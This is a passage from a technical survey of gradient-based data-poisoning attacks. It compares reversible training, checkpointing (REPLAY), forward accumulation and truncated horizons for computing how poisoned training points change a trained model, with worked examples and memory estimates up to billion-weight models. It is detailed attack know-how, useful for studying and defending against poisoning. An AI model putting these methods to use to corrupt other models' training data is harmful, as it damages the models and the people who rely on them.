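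A decay of 1 would lose no information, but training would then never settle, like a ball rolling without friction. Maclaurin and colleagues see this as a deep problem because training ideally takes every starting point to the same optimum, which then contains no information about where training began. Reversing training therefore requires storing the lost digits.

### The information buffer

The lost bits take very little memory to store, however. With a decay of 0.9, each multiplication maps ten possible values to nine, which loses only $\log_2(10/9)\approx 0.15$ bits on average. Storing a fraction of a bit is difficult, so Maclaurin and colleagues keep an extra integer, called the information buffer, for each velocity. They write the decay as a ratio, here 9/10, and store weights and velocities as 64-bit integers. Each multiplication then works as follows.

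1. Multiply the buffer by 10 and add the value's last digit.
2. Remove the last digit from the value and multiply what is left by 9.
3. Divide the buffer by 9. Add the remainder to the value, and keep the quotient as the new buffer.

Start with the value 57 and an empty buffer. The buffer becomes 7. The value becomes 5 and then 45. Dividing the buffer by 9 gives a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 7, so the value ends up at 52 and the buffer is empty again. (The true product is 51.3.)

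The same procedure with 9 and 10 exchanged undoes this. Dividing 52 by 9 gives 5 with a remainder of 7. The 7 goes into the buffer, and multiplying the 5 by 10 gives 50. Dividing the buffer by 10 leaves a remainder of 7, and adding this to 50 restores the value to 57.

The buffer stayed empty because step 3 stored the lost digit in the value itself. After a whole number is multiplied by 9, adding any digit from 0 to 8 doesn't change the quotient when the result is later divided by 9, but adding a 9 does. Three more multiplications take the value from 52 to 47, 43 and 39, and the buffer is empty after each one. At 39, the lost digit is 9, so the buffer becomes 9. Dividing the buffer by 9 gives a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 0, so the value becomes 27 and the buffer holds 1.

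This result is well below the true product, 35.1. The error can be about eight units in the last place, which is large for a two-digit number but negligible for a 64-bit integer.

For a decay of 0.9, Maclaurin and colleagues calculate that the buffer reduces memory by a factor of 200 compared with storing a 32-bit number for each weight at each step. For a decay of 0.98, the information loss is only 0.029 bits per step and the factor is 1,000. The network with a gigabyte of weights would need about 48 gigabytes of buffer for 10,000 steps at a decay of 0.9, instead of 10 terabytes. Memory still grows with the number of steps, but much more slowly.

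The buffer stores only the information lost when the velocity decays. To recover the earlier velocity, the backward pass must also add back the gradient that the forward pass subtracted, identical to the last bit, so it has to use the same minibatches and do the arithmetic in the same order. Maclaurin and colleagues thought the method could presumably be extended to RMSprop and Adam, which also keep a decaying average of squared gradients, but did not try it.

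### The 2017 poisoning algorithm

Muñoz-González and colleagues brought reversal to poisoning, but for plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, and without a buffer. In the notation of the previous section, their back-gradient algorithm starts with $g=0$ and with $a$ equal to the validation gradient at $w_T$. Then, for $t=T$ down to 1, it repeats four lines:

1. $g\leftarrow g-\eta B_t^{\top}a$
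2. $a\leftarrow a-\eta H_t a$
3. Compute the training gradient at $w_t$, $\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t)$.
4. $w_{t-1}\leftarrow w_t+\eta\,\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,w_t)$

The output is $g$, plus the explicit term for kernelized learners.

Lines 1 and 2 perform the backward recursion, but they evaluate the second derivatives one step late, as the previous section mentioned. Domke's version evaluates them at the correct step. Moving lines 3 and 4 ahead of lines 1 and 2 would correct the 2017 listing, whose last pass recovers $w_0$ but never uses it.

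Lines 3 and 4 are meant to recover the earlier weights. The learner subtracted the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, so undoing the step means adding that gradient back. But $w_{t-1}$ is unknown, so the listing uses the gradient at $w_t$ instead. The substitution is easy to miss because Muñoz-González and colleagues label this gradient $\mathbf{g}_{t-1}$, the symbol they use for the gradient at $w_{t-1}$ in their training algorithm. They also write the step size in line 4 as $\alpha$, which they do not define and which has to be $\eta$. Together, the two lines perform gradient ascent on the training loss, starting from the final weights.

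In the three-step example from the previous section, training took the weight from 0 to 0.875 with a step size of 0.5. The training gradient at 0.875 is −0.125, so the first reversal gives 0.875 − 0.0625 = 0.8125. The actual weight before that step was 0.75, and the gap widens with each further reversal.

| Weight | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| $w_3$ | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| $w_2$ | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
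| $w_1$ | 0.5 | 0.719 |
| $w_0$ | 0 | 0.578 |

Each training step halved the distance to the minimum at 1, so undoing a step should double it. The listing's rule multiplies it by only 1.5. More generally, along a direction of curvature $\lambda$, a training step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, and the listing's rule multiplies it by $1+\eta\lambda$. After $T$ steps forward and $T$ steps back, the recovered starting point's distance from the minimum is $(1-\eta^2\lambda^2)^T$ times the true distance. This factor is 42% in the example. Over 60 steps, it is 55% if $\eta\lambda=0.1$ but more than 99% if $\eta\lambda=0.01$.

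### When the wrong weights do no harm

The listing still gives the correct hypergradient in this example, 0.0766, because the recovered weights affect the calculation only through $H_t$ and $B_t$, and here $H$ is 1 and $B$ is −0.1 at every weight. $H$ and $B$ are constant whenever the training loss is jointly quadratic in the weights and the poison. In those cases, neither the approximate reversal nor the late second derivatives affect the result.

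A loss that is quadratic in the weights alone is not enough. Suppose that the model now predicts $wx$ from a feature $x$. Nine tenths of the examples have feature 1 and target 0, and the rest are poison with target 10 and a feature that the attacker can change, currently also 1. The training gradient is still $w-1$, so training goes through the same weights as before, and the curvature is still 1 everywhere. But the attacker is now moving a feature, and $B$ becomes $0.2w-1$, which depends on the weight. With the validation loss still at $\tfrac12w^2$, the two errors have these effects:

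| Where the second derivatives are taken | Hypergradient | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True weights, correct step | 0.678 | none |
| True weights, one step late | 0.645 | −4.8% |
| Recovered weights, correct step | 0.650 | −4.1% |
| Recovered weights, one step late (as printed) | 0.638 | −5.9% |

Adaline, the simplest learner that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked, is one such case because it fits a linear function by squared error and the attacker changes features. With a single feature, a 6% error makes the attacker's step slightly shorter. With hundreds of features, the error can differ between components, which also changes the step's direction.

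In logistic regression, the curvature also changes. Each example adds an amount proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of its class. If the weights start at zero, every prediction is 0.5 and $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 once the model predicts 0.9. A reversal that doesn't get back to the early weights will therefore use curvatures from late in training for the early steps. In a neural network, the curvature can change far more and even change sign.

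The errors stay small when training uses small steps, because neighbouring weights are then close together and their gradients are nearly equal. They also stay small when training has nearly converged, at least if the loss is convex. Gradient ascent from a point close to the minimum hardly moves at first, so the listing takes most of its second derivatives near $w_T$. Its result and the exact unrolled gradient then both approach the truncated series for the implicit formula. Neither argument applies to a neural network stopped early.

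It is unclear how much this affected the 2017 experiments. The program behind them may not have followed the listing, and it had no need to reverse training for logistic regression on digits, which involved 60 steps and 2 megabytes of weights. Muñoz-González and colleagues compared their attack on digits with random label flips, not with an attack that used exact hypergradients. Their measurements of damage are valid either way, because they trained a model on the finished poison and counted its errors on separate test data. An inexact gradient would mean only that a better search might have found more damaging poison.

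### Is plain gradient descent reversible?

Muñoz-González and colleagues write that exact reversal is feasible for many gradient-based procedures, including gradient descent with a fixed step size, but *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* describes even stochastic gradient descent without momentum as non-reversible. Both are right, in different senses of "reversible". The term can mean that a training step has only one possible starting point, that there is a formula for that starting point, or that the formula remains accurate despite rounding.

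A plain gradient descent step can often be traced back to only one starting point. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves this for step sizes below $1/L$ when the gradients at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. If two different weights $u$ and $w$ landed on the same point after one step, $u-w$ would equal the step size times the difference between their gradients. But that product is always shorter than $u-w$, so this cannot happen. The paper also shows that every point has a starting point that leads to it.

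Reversal can fail if either condition is violated. In the toy problem, where $L$ is 1, a step size of 1 takes every starting weight to the minimum in a single step, so no method could recover the starting weight. Networks with ReLU units violate the condition on the gradient, because the gradient jumps when a unit switches on. Suppose a ReLU unit's only input is a bias $b$ and the loss equals the unit's output. With a step size of 0.1, a bias of 0.05 moves to −0.05, because the gradient is 1 while the unit is on. A bias that starts at −0.05 stays there, because the unit is off, so after one step the two runs are identical. With momentum, the runs could still be told apart by their velocities.

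Even when plain gradient descent has a unique inverse, no general formula gives it. In the 2016 proof, finding the previous weights is itself a minimization problem. One way to solve it appears in *Memory-efficient Learning for Large-scale Computational Imaging* (2020), which deals with image-reconstruction networks whose layers are gradient steps. To undo such a layer, it repeats

$$u\leftarrow w_t+\eta\,\nabla_w L_{\text{tr}}(x,u)$$

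until $u$ stops changing. This converges to the true $w_{t-1}$ under the same condition, a step size below $1/L$. If the iteration starts from $u=w_t$, its first pass is exactly the 2017 rule. In the toy problem, that pass takes 0.875 to 0.8125, and the next two give 0.781 and 0.766, on the way to the true value of 0.75.

Muñoz-González and colleagues could therefore have made their reversal as accurate as they liked by repeating lines 3 and 4 with $w_t$ held fixed. Each pass needs another training gradient. When $\eta\lambda$ is at most 0.01 in every direction, each pass reduces the error at least a hundredfold, so three or four passes are enough for single precision. In the toy problem, each pass halves the error, so about 20 would be needed.

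*Adaptive higher order reversible integrators for memory efficient deep learning* (2024) uses "reversible" only for networks with an explicit formula that exactly inverts each forward step. By that definition, gradient descent with momentum is reversible, but plain gradient descent isn't.

Rounding can make training impossible to reverse even when each step has an exact inverse. After 60 steps of the toy problem, the weight should be $1-2^{-60}$, but double precision rounds this to 1. Every starting weight between 0 and 2 also ends at 1, so the starting weight cannot be recovered. In a direction where $\eta\lambda=0.01$, undoing 60 steps magnifies an error by a factor of only 1.8. Reversal therefore fails first in the steep directions, where training converges fastest.

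Gradient descent with momentum also loses information, but the loss is easier to repair. It happens only when the learner multiplies the velocity by $\gamma$, at a rate that is known in advance and the same for every weight. The other operations add a computable quantity to a stored one, and integer arithmetic can subtract it exactly. In plain gradient descent, the rate of information loss depends on the curvature of the training loss in each direction, so there is no fixed ratio for the information buffer to use.

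Reversal is easier when the designer can choose what to reverse. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds language models from layers that invert exactly, some of them based on the leapfrog method for simulating frictionless motion. Backpropagation can then rebuild each layer's activations instead of storing them, which cuts activation memory by up to a factor of ten. This saves memory within a single training step, but the unrolled attack has to go back through thousands of steps. The poisoner also has less freedom, because the victim chooses the optimizer. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* rejects reversal because many optimizers do not allow it and because it has precision problems. It instead reruns parts of the training from stored states.

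## Checkpointing and forward accumulation as alternatives to reversal

Instead of reversing training to recover the earlier weights, an attacker can store them all, store a few and recompute the rest, or skip the backward pass by computing derivatives while the model trains. The best choice depends on the horizon $T$, the number of weights $p$, and the number of poisoned input values $m$, which is 784 for a single 28-by-28 image.

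### When storage is enough

Muñoz-González and colleagues justify reversal by arguing that storing the sequence of weights would be infeasible for learners with many parameters, but their own experiments used much smaller models. The 450,000 weights of their convolutional network take 1.8 megabytes per step, or 108 megabytes over 60 steps, the horizon they used for logistic regression. A high-end graphics card of the time had 12 gigabytes of memory.

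Memory runs out much sooner if the attacker hands the whole training loop to an automatic differentiation library, because the library keeps the intermediate results of every operation at every step, including the activations (the outputs of every unit). *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* puts the total at terabytes even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits. The attacker can avoid this by differentiating one step at a time and storing only the weights and whatever else the optimizer carries over between steps. The library then recomputes each step's activations when the backward pass reaches that step. The figure of 108 megabytes assumes this approach.

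In *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) derived this step-by-step version for any smooth optimizer, reversible or not. They applied it to data cleaning, which is close to the opposite of poisoning. They took 5,000 training digits, gave half of them wrong labels, and assigned each example an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They then used hypergradients through training to adjust these weights to lower the loss on 5,000 clean validation digits, and dropped the examples whose weights ended at zero. Test accuracy was 90.1%, against 87.7% for a model trained on everything and 90.5% for one trained without the mislabelled digits. The classifier had fewer than 8,000 parameters, so storing its whole training history was easy.

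A model with a billion weights, trained for 4,096 steps by gradient descent with momentum, has a full training history of 33 terabytes, because each state holds a weight and a velocity for every parameter and takes 8 gigabytes. Adam, which keeps two running averages per parameter, would need 50% more storage. *GUILD* (2026), which uses hypergradients to measure how each demonstration affects a robot's final behaviour, treats storing even a few hundred models as potentially impractical.

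### Carrying the derivatives forward

Forward accumulation needs no history at all. Let $Z_t$ be the derivative of the weights $w_t$ with respect to the poison, a matrix with $p$ rows and $m$ columns. Differentiating one training step gives

$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t-\eta\,(H_tZ_t+B_t),\qquad Z_0=0.$$

The attacker updates $Z$ alongside the weights, using second derivatives at the current weights only. When training ends, she multiplies by the validation gradient:

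$$\nabla_x L_{\text{val}}(w_T)=Z_T^{\top}\,\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_T).$$

In the earlier three-step example, where $H$ is 1, $B$ is −0.1 and the step size is 0.5, $Z$ goes from 0 to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875. Multiplying 0.0875 by the validation gradient of 0.875 gives 0.0766, the same value as the backward pass.

The difficulty with forward accumulation is the size of $Z$. The backward pass starts from one number, the validation loss, and carries one vector of length $p$, while the forward pass needs a column of $Z$ for every value in the poison. For a single 28-by-28 image and 450,000 weights, $Z$ has 353 million entries and takes 1.4 gigabytes. Each training step also needs 784 Hessian-vector products, compared with one in the backward pass.

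The attacker can save memory by computing one column at a time, but the total time stays the same. The metagradient attack on colour images optimises three million pixel values, so this approach would need three million passes through training. At one minute per pass, a single update of the poison would take nearly six years.

Franceschi and colleagues measured this trade-off on networks trained for 1,000 steps. In a network with 199,210 weights, the backward method's running time stayed essentially constant as they added hyperparameters, while the forward method's rose in proportion. When they kept two hyperparameters and enlarged the network, the backward method's memory use grew in proportion to the number of weights, while the forward method's did not grow.

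Forward accumulation therefore suits tuning a few settings of a large model. Franceschi and colleagues used it to tune a step size, a momentum factor and the weight of a secondary task in a speech network with more than 15 million weights. Because $Z$ gives a usable gradient at any moment, they updated the settings every 200 minibatches instead of waiting for training to finish. This reached 62.0% accuracy in 164 minutes, while a random search reached 60.4% in 300 minutes. When they waited for a fixed number of full passes through the data before each update, they saw no appreciable progress in 24 hours.

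An attacker could reduce the computation by following one random direction through the space of possible poisons instead of all $m$ columns. Multiplying the slope along that direction by the direction itself gives an estimate of the hypergradient that is correct on average, if the random direction is chosen suitably. But with three million pixel values, the cosine of the angle between a single estimate and the true hypergradient is typically around 1/1,750, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Averaging estimates from many directions would help, but it would require many more passes.

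### Recomputing from checkpoints

Checkpointing still uses a backward pass but stores only some of the training states. When a missing state is needed, the attacker recomputes it by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. Storing every other state halves the memory and adds half a training run of computation.

Maclaurin and colleagues considered checkpointing in 2015 and judged that it would need too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. That is true if the attacker stores a fixed fraction of the states. For the gigabyte of weights in their example, storing the weights and velocities at every tenth step of a 10,000-step run would still take 2 terabytes. The attacker needs much less storage if she also places checkpoints inside the stretches she recomputes.

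REPLAY, the algorithm in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, does this recursively. It splits training into $k$ segments, splits each segment into $k$ smaller ones, and continues until a segment is only $k$ steps long. For $T=4{,}096$ and $k=16$, there are three levels, since $16^3=4{,}096$:

1. Fix every random choice, as for any exact unrolled gradient, so that rerunning a stretch of training reproduces the same states.
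2. Train for all 4,096 steps, saving the state at the start of each of 16 segments of 256 steps. Compute the validation gradient at the final weights.
3. Go to the last segment and rerun it from its saved state, saving the start of each of its 16 blocks of 16 steps.
4. Go to the last block and rerun it, saving all 16 states.
5. Run the backward recursion through those 16 steps and delete their states. Repeat from step 4 for the block before, and from step 3 whenever a segment is finished.

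Each level stores at most 16 states, for a total of at most 48 instead of 4,096. For the billion-weight model, this is 384 gigabytes instead of 33 terabytes. The paper's formula for the number of training steps is $T(1+\log_k T)$, which is four runs' worth here. The exact count is 11,776 steps, or just under three runs. The first run takes 4,096 steps, and each of the other two levels takes 3,840 because the last few steps of a segment never need rerunning.

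By the earlier estimate, a hypergradient with all states stored takes four or five times as much computation as training alone. REPLAY adds a little less than twice the computation of training, so it increases the total by less than half while reducing storage by a factor of 85.

The choice of $k$ trades memory against recomputation. Setting $k=64$ gives two levels, at most 128 states and about two runs, while $k=4$ gives six levels, 24 states and just under five runs. Setting $k=2$ also needs 24 states but takes six and a half runs, so it is never the better choice. In the example of Maclaurin and colleagues, $k=10$ would need 40 states, or 80 gigabytes, not far from the 48 gigabytes their information buffer takes.

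The recursion is an old technique. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* presents REPLAY as a case of rematerialization, which means recomputing values instead of storing them. The paper claims only to be the first to apply this form of rematerialization to gradients through training.

### Replay needs the same run twice

The first step of the procedure is easy to get wrong. *State-Aware Activation Recomputation with Replay Contracts and Selective Preservation* (2026) studies recomputation within a single training step and lists ways that rerunning unchanged code can yield gradients of a different computation. For example, buffers may have changed since the first run, or random draws may not repeat. The same hazards apply across training, where the running averages in normalization layers and the random number generator's state must both match the original run.

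Small rounding differences matter much less in forward replay than in reversal. If each training step shrinks the distance to the minimum by 10% along some direction, replaying 256 steps shrinks a small error in that direction by a factor of about 500 billion. Reversing those steps of plain gradient descent would magnify the error by the same factor. However, forward replay also magnifies errors where the training loss curves downward.

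Here is how the four methods compare for the billion-weight model with three million poisoned pixel values. The time covers only the training steps each method has to run, except for forward accumulation, where each run also carries a column of derivatives.

| Method | Time | Memory | Time in the example | Memory in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every state | $T$ | $Tp$ | 1 run | 33 TB |
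| Reverse, with an information buffer | $T$ | $p$, plus a fraction of a bit per weight per step | 2 runs | about 94 GB |
| REPLAY, $k=16$ | $T\log_k T$ | $p\,k\log_k T$ | 3 runs | 384 GB |
| Forward, one column at a time | $Tm$ | $p$ | 3 million runs | 16 GB |

Reversal looks better than REPLAY in both respects when the victim trains with momentum. But it requires an update rule that can be undone and weights in a fixed-point format, which current large-scale training does not support. REPLAY works with ordinary floating-point numbers and any smooth, deterministic training procedure, including Adam.

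### How far REPLAY has been taken

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* states that REPLAY can compute exact hypergradients for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. The paper's largest experiments required less. One fine-tuned a language model with two billion parameters, but trained only a small set of added parameters. The adjustable data weights entered the calculation at a single step, 150 steps before the end. In another experiment, which selected image-and-text data, they entered at step 2,800 of 3,125. States before that step do not depend on the data weights, so the backward pass can stop there.

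A poisoner can't take this shortcut, because her points are used in every pass through the data. The paper's poisoning experiment differentiated through a whole training run, but only for a small image classifier trained for 12 passes. A full-length attack on a billion-weight model seems possible from the memory arithmetic, but the paper does not attempt one.

It also lists the remaining limitations. A backward pass over a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. The implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic, whereas much large-model training uses 16-bit numbers. Even when the gradient can be computed, it is useful only if training is smooth enough. The updates to the poison must run one after another, so extra machines can speed up each training run but can't start later updates early.

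### Making each backward step cheaper

Checkpointing reduces the number of stored states but not the activations that a single backward step needs, which for large models can fill a device's memory on their own. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) introduces MixFlow-MG, which reduces these activations.

The standard implementation computes the product of the Hessian with the vector $a$ by backpropagating through backpropagation, which stores the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. Because the Hessian is symmetric, $a^{\top}H$ and $Ha$ contain the same numbers, so Kemaev and colleagues instead compute how the training gradient changes as the weights move along $a$. This is the exact version of the finite-difference formula for Hessian-vector products given earlier. It is also forward accumulation applied to one training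 step and one direction, which takes little compute.

In tests on language models with 57 to 306 million weights, the method cut activation memory by roughly three quarters in about 80% of configurations. It also shortened every run, by a median of 12% and at most 25%. The memory savings grew with the number of layers, reaching 90% on GPUs and 96% on Google's TPUs for the largest models, which had up to 16 billion weights. For models with a billion weights or more, however, the standard version needs more than ten times the available memory, so those savings are relative to a program that could not run.

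These tests used horizons of only 2, 4 or 8 steps, and the measurements did not include the memory for stored states. With thousands of steps, the stored states would take up most of the memory unless the attacker also used checkpointing. REPLAY and MixFlow-MG reduce different parts of the memory use, so an attacker could in principle use both.

Other recent methods save memory by giving up the exact unrolled gradient. *BROS* (2026) works in randomly chosen subspaces. Each round, it makes one small update to the model, the solution of the linear system for the inverse Hessian, and the outer variables. It uses the implicit formula, and the standard theory for such methods assumes a strongly convex training loss. *PERK* (2025), which trains language models to adapt to long documents, keeps unrolling but runs the backward pass through only the last few training steps. Its memory use therefore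 depends on the number of steps kept rather than the length of training, and its hypergradients are somewhat less accurate.

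## Truncation and the bias of short horizons

Memory and computing time grow with the horizon, so attackers have a reason to compute the hypergradient through fewer steps than the victim will train for. Papers call this truncation, but they use the word for three different shortcuts, each of which ignores a different part of the poison's effect.

### Three shortcuts with one name

The simplest shortcut is to train for only $T$ steps and differentiate through all of them, as Muñoz-González and colleagues did. This gives the exact hypergradient for a victim who also stops after $T$ steps. If the victim trains for longer, the attacker misses the poison's later effects and measures the validation loss at intermediate weights instead of the victim's final ones.

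With a shortened backward pass, as in *PERK*, the attacker trains for as long as the victim does but runs the backward recursion only through the last $K$ steps. She takes the validation gradient at the right weights but ignores the poison's influence on earlier steps, as if the poison had entered the training set $K$ steps before the end. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) uses a less computationally demanding version with $K=5$ to tune step sizes, momentum and weight penalties while a network trains. It evaluates all five terms at the current weights, as in the truncated series for the inverse Hessian.

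In a look-ahead, the attacker starts from a partly trained model, runs a few training steps, and differentiates the resulting validation loss. She ignores both how the poison affected earlier training and everything that happens after those steps. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) studied truncated windows in reinforcement learning in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*. They point out that a shorter window changes the objective itself, before any backpropagation.

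The earlier toy problem, with one weight, a step size of 0.5 and the poison at 10, shows the difference. Suppose the victim trains for ten steps and the attacker can differentiate through only three of them.

| Method | Weight at which she measures the loss | Hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | 0.999 | 0.0998 |
| Run shortened to three steps | 0.875 | 0.0766 |
| Ten steps, backward pass through the last three | 0.999 | 0.0874 |
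| Look-ahead of three steps from step 3 | 0.984 | 0.0861 |

All three shortcuts underestimate the hypergradient. In a model with many weights, they also shrink some of its components much more than others.

### Two directions of curvature

In an example with two weights, the training loss has curvature 1 along the first weight and 0.01 along the second, and the learner's step size is 0.1. The validation loss has the same curvatures, and its minimum lies one unit from the trained weights in each direction, so the validation gradient is 1 in the steep direction and 0.01 in the flat one. The poison has two features, each pushing equally hard on a different weight. Training starts at the minimum of the training loss to isolate the effect of the horizon.

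If the victim trains to convergence, moving the first feature by one unit shifts the first weight by 1, and moving the second feature by one unit shifts the second weight by 100. Multiplying these shifts by the validation gradient gives a hypergradient of 1 for each feature, so the attacker should move both equally.

By the earlier formula, an attacker who unrolls $T$ steps captures a share $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of the true effect along a direction of curvature $\lambda$. At $T=60$, this share is $1-0.9^{60}$, or 99.8%, in the steep direction and $1-0.999^{60}$, or 5.8%, in the flat one. The truncated hypergradient is therefore (0.998, 0.058) instead of the true (1, 1).

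| Horizon $T$ | Share kept, curvature 1 | Share kept, curvature 0.01 | Angle from the true hypergradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99.8% | 5.8% | 42° |
| 200 | 100% | 18.1% | 35° |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63.2% | 13° |
| 5,000 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.2° |

Keeping 99% of the effect takes 44 steps in the steep direction and 4,603 in the flat one. Because the weights never move in this example, a shortened backward pass keeps the same shares of the effect, with $K$ in place of $T$.

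The error can also reverse the sign of a component. Suppose a third feature pushes the first weight as hard as the first feature does, and pushes the second weight twice as hard in the opposite direction. Its true hypergradient is 1 − 2 = −1. At $T=60$ the attacker computes 0.998 − 0.117 = 0.88 and moves the feature the wrong way. She needs a horizon of at least 693 steps to get the sign right.

After 60 steps, the hypergradient's direction is off by 42°, but this error would not be visible in the calculation, because a 61st step changes the hypergradient by only 0.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues chose their horizons to get stable gradients, but a gradient can look stable when its components along steep directions of the loss have settled and those along flat directions are still growing slowly.

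The example assumes a victim who trains to convergence. If the victim instead stops after 60 steps, the 60-step hypergradient is exact, so the bias depends on the gap between the attacker's horizon and the length of the victim's training.

The truncation bias also depends on the model. An L2 penalty, which punishes large weights, adds the same amount to the curvature in every direction. If it adds 0.05, the flat direction's curvature rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and the share that 60 steps keep rises from 5.8% to 30%. With a fixed short horizon, an attacker would then compute better gradients against a regularized model than against an unregularized one, and could underestimate how much regularization helps.

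### How large the error can be

Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2019) analysed the shortened backward pass in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*. They assume that the learner runs plain gradient descent on a twice-differentiable training loss, that the loss has curvature of at least $\alpha>0$ and at most $L$ in every direction, and that the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$. Write $g_K$ for the hypergradient from the last $K$ steps, $g_T$ for the one from all $T$, and $M$ for the largest norm of the mixed derivatives $B_t$ during training. Their bound is then

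$$\|g_K-g_T\|\;\le\;\frac{(1-\eta\alpha)^K}{\alpha}\,M\,\|\nabla_w L_{\text{val}}(w_T)\|.$$

Each step of the backward recursion multiplies the vector $a$ by $I-\eta H_t$, which shrinks its norm to at most $1-\eta\alpha$ times its previous value. Every term the attacker drops comes after at least $K$ such steps, and summing the dropped terms as a geometric series gives the factor $1/\alpha$.

In the two-curvature example, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so at $K=60$ the bound's leading factor is 94, while the largest possible effect is 100. The flat direction loses exactly 94, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, and it guarantees almost nothing at this horizon. At the largest step size allowed, reducing the factor to 1% of its initial value requires a horizon of about 4.6 times the condition number $L/\alpha$.

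Neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions. Shaban and colleagues give a second bound for a loss that curves upward only around the last $K$ steps. A step through a region of negative curvature can double an error, so this bound doubles with every earlier step that the attacker drops, and dropping 100 steps multiplies it by about $10^{30}$.

These are worst cases. In the same paper's experiments on several hyperparameter-tuning and meta-learning tasks, a backward pass through a few steps often performed about as well as the full one, while using far less memory and half the computing time. The bound compares two backward passes over the same training run, so it does not cover a shortened run, where the attacker's final weights are also wrong.

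A longer horizon isn't always more accurate, because the error can rise temporarily before it falls, which Scieur and colleagues named the curse of unrolling. If the poison changes the curvature in the flat direction above, the part of the error with the factor $T(1-\eta h)^{T-1}$ is 6.5 times as large at $T=1{,}000$ as at $T=60$, and it doesn't fall back to its 60-step level until about step 4,300. An attacker who tried 60, 200 and 1,000 steps could reasonably but wrongly conclude that short horizons are better. Vuorio and colleagues likewise see no reason to expect the bias of look-aheads to fall steadily as the window grows.

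### Short-horizon bias in learning rates

The best-known measurements of the problem come from tuning learning rates (step sizes). Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They began with a noisy quadratic, a simplified model of minibatch training in which the loss has a fixed curvature in each direction but its minimum moves randomly at each step.

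In this problem, the noise makes the weights jitter, which raises the loss most in the steep directions. A smaller learning rate reduces the jitter at once, but progress in the flat directions needs a large learning rate and lowers the loss only slowly. Tuning the learning rate to minimize the loss one step ahead therefore accounts for the immediate gain from less jitter but for almost none of the slow progress given up.

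Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 weights and 250 training steps. They compared a greedy schedule, which picks the learning rate and momentum that minimize the loss after the next step, with one optimized for the final loss.

| Schedule | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Greedy, one step ahead | 63.86 |
| Best fixed learning rate and momentum | 42.19 |
| Optimized for step 250 | 4.25 |

The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then reduced the rate. The greedy schedule cut the learning rate almost immediately and ended up worse than a constant schedule.

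The bias arises only with both noise and unequal curvatures. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that the greedy choice is optimal for a noisy problem with a single weight, trained without momentum.

They then trained a small network on handwritten digits and tuned the initial learning rate and the exponent that controls how fast the rate decays, for horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best exponent at 100 steps was more than 100 times the best one at 20,000. Their formula divides the initial rate by 5 to the power of the exponent at step 20,000, so an exponent of 0.05, for instance, would divide it by 1.1 and an exponent of 5 by about 3,000. When they trained for 20,000 steps with the schedule tuned for 100, the final training loss was over 1,000 times as high as with the schedule tuned for 20,000. The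 gap in test error was smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

Adjusting the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead did no better. When Wu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, the rate quickly fell to very small values from widely different starting points. When they tried to remove the noise by using the same minibatch for all five steps, the learning rate instead became so high that training was unstable.

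### How far this carries over to poison

On a quadratic loss without noise, the learning rate changes only how fast the weights reach the minimum, but a poison point moves the minimum itself. The two-curvature example has no noise, yet its 60-step hypergradient is wrong by 42° because the weights need thousands of steps to follow the minimum in the flat direction. The finding that short horizons are harmless without noise therefore does not extend to poisoning, even with training on the full dataset at every step.

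The neglect of flat directions does carry over to poisoning. A short-sighted poisoner gives up damage in those directions, just as a greedy tuner gives up progress.

A short horizon can also make some poison look more harmful than it is. Suppose a model fits one weight to clean data with curvature 1, starting one unit from the minimum, with a step size of 0.01. The attacker replaces a tenth of the data with points whose only feature is 0. These points do not move the minimum, but they slow training by shrinking the gradient by a tenth. After 60 steps the validation loss is 0.169 instead of 0.150, a rise of 13%. After 1,000 steps it is below 0.00000001 with or without the poison. An attacker with a horizon of 60 steps would therefore overestimate the damage to a victim who trains for 1,000.

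The orders-of-magnitude bias that Wu and colleagues found for learning rates probably does not carry over to poisoning. Their tuner could shrink the rate almost to zero, and the consequences accumulated over thousands of steps. A poisoner works inside a feasible set, and many attacks discard the length of the hypergradient. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, for example, rescale it to a fixed length before each update. If the pixels eventually reach their limits of 0 or 1, only the sign of each component matters. A short horizon then weakens the attack through components with the wrong sign and through poison whose effects fade as training goes on.

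Wu and colleagues suggest that short horizons might be safe if training were better conditioned, meaning that the curvatures were more nearly equal. When the loss is convex, every successful training method reaches the same minimum, so a poisoner can unroll a faster optimizer than the victim's and still get the right gradient. For a neural network, though, a different optimizer may reach a different minimum.

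### Evidence that a short horizon may not matter much

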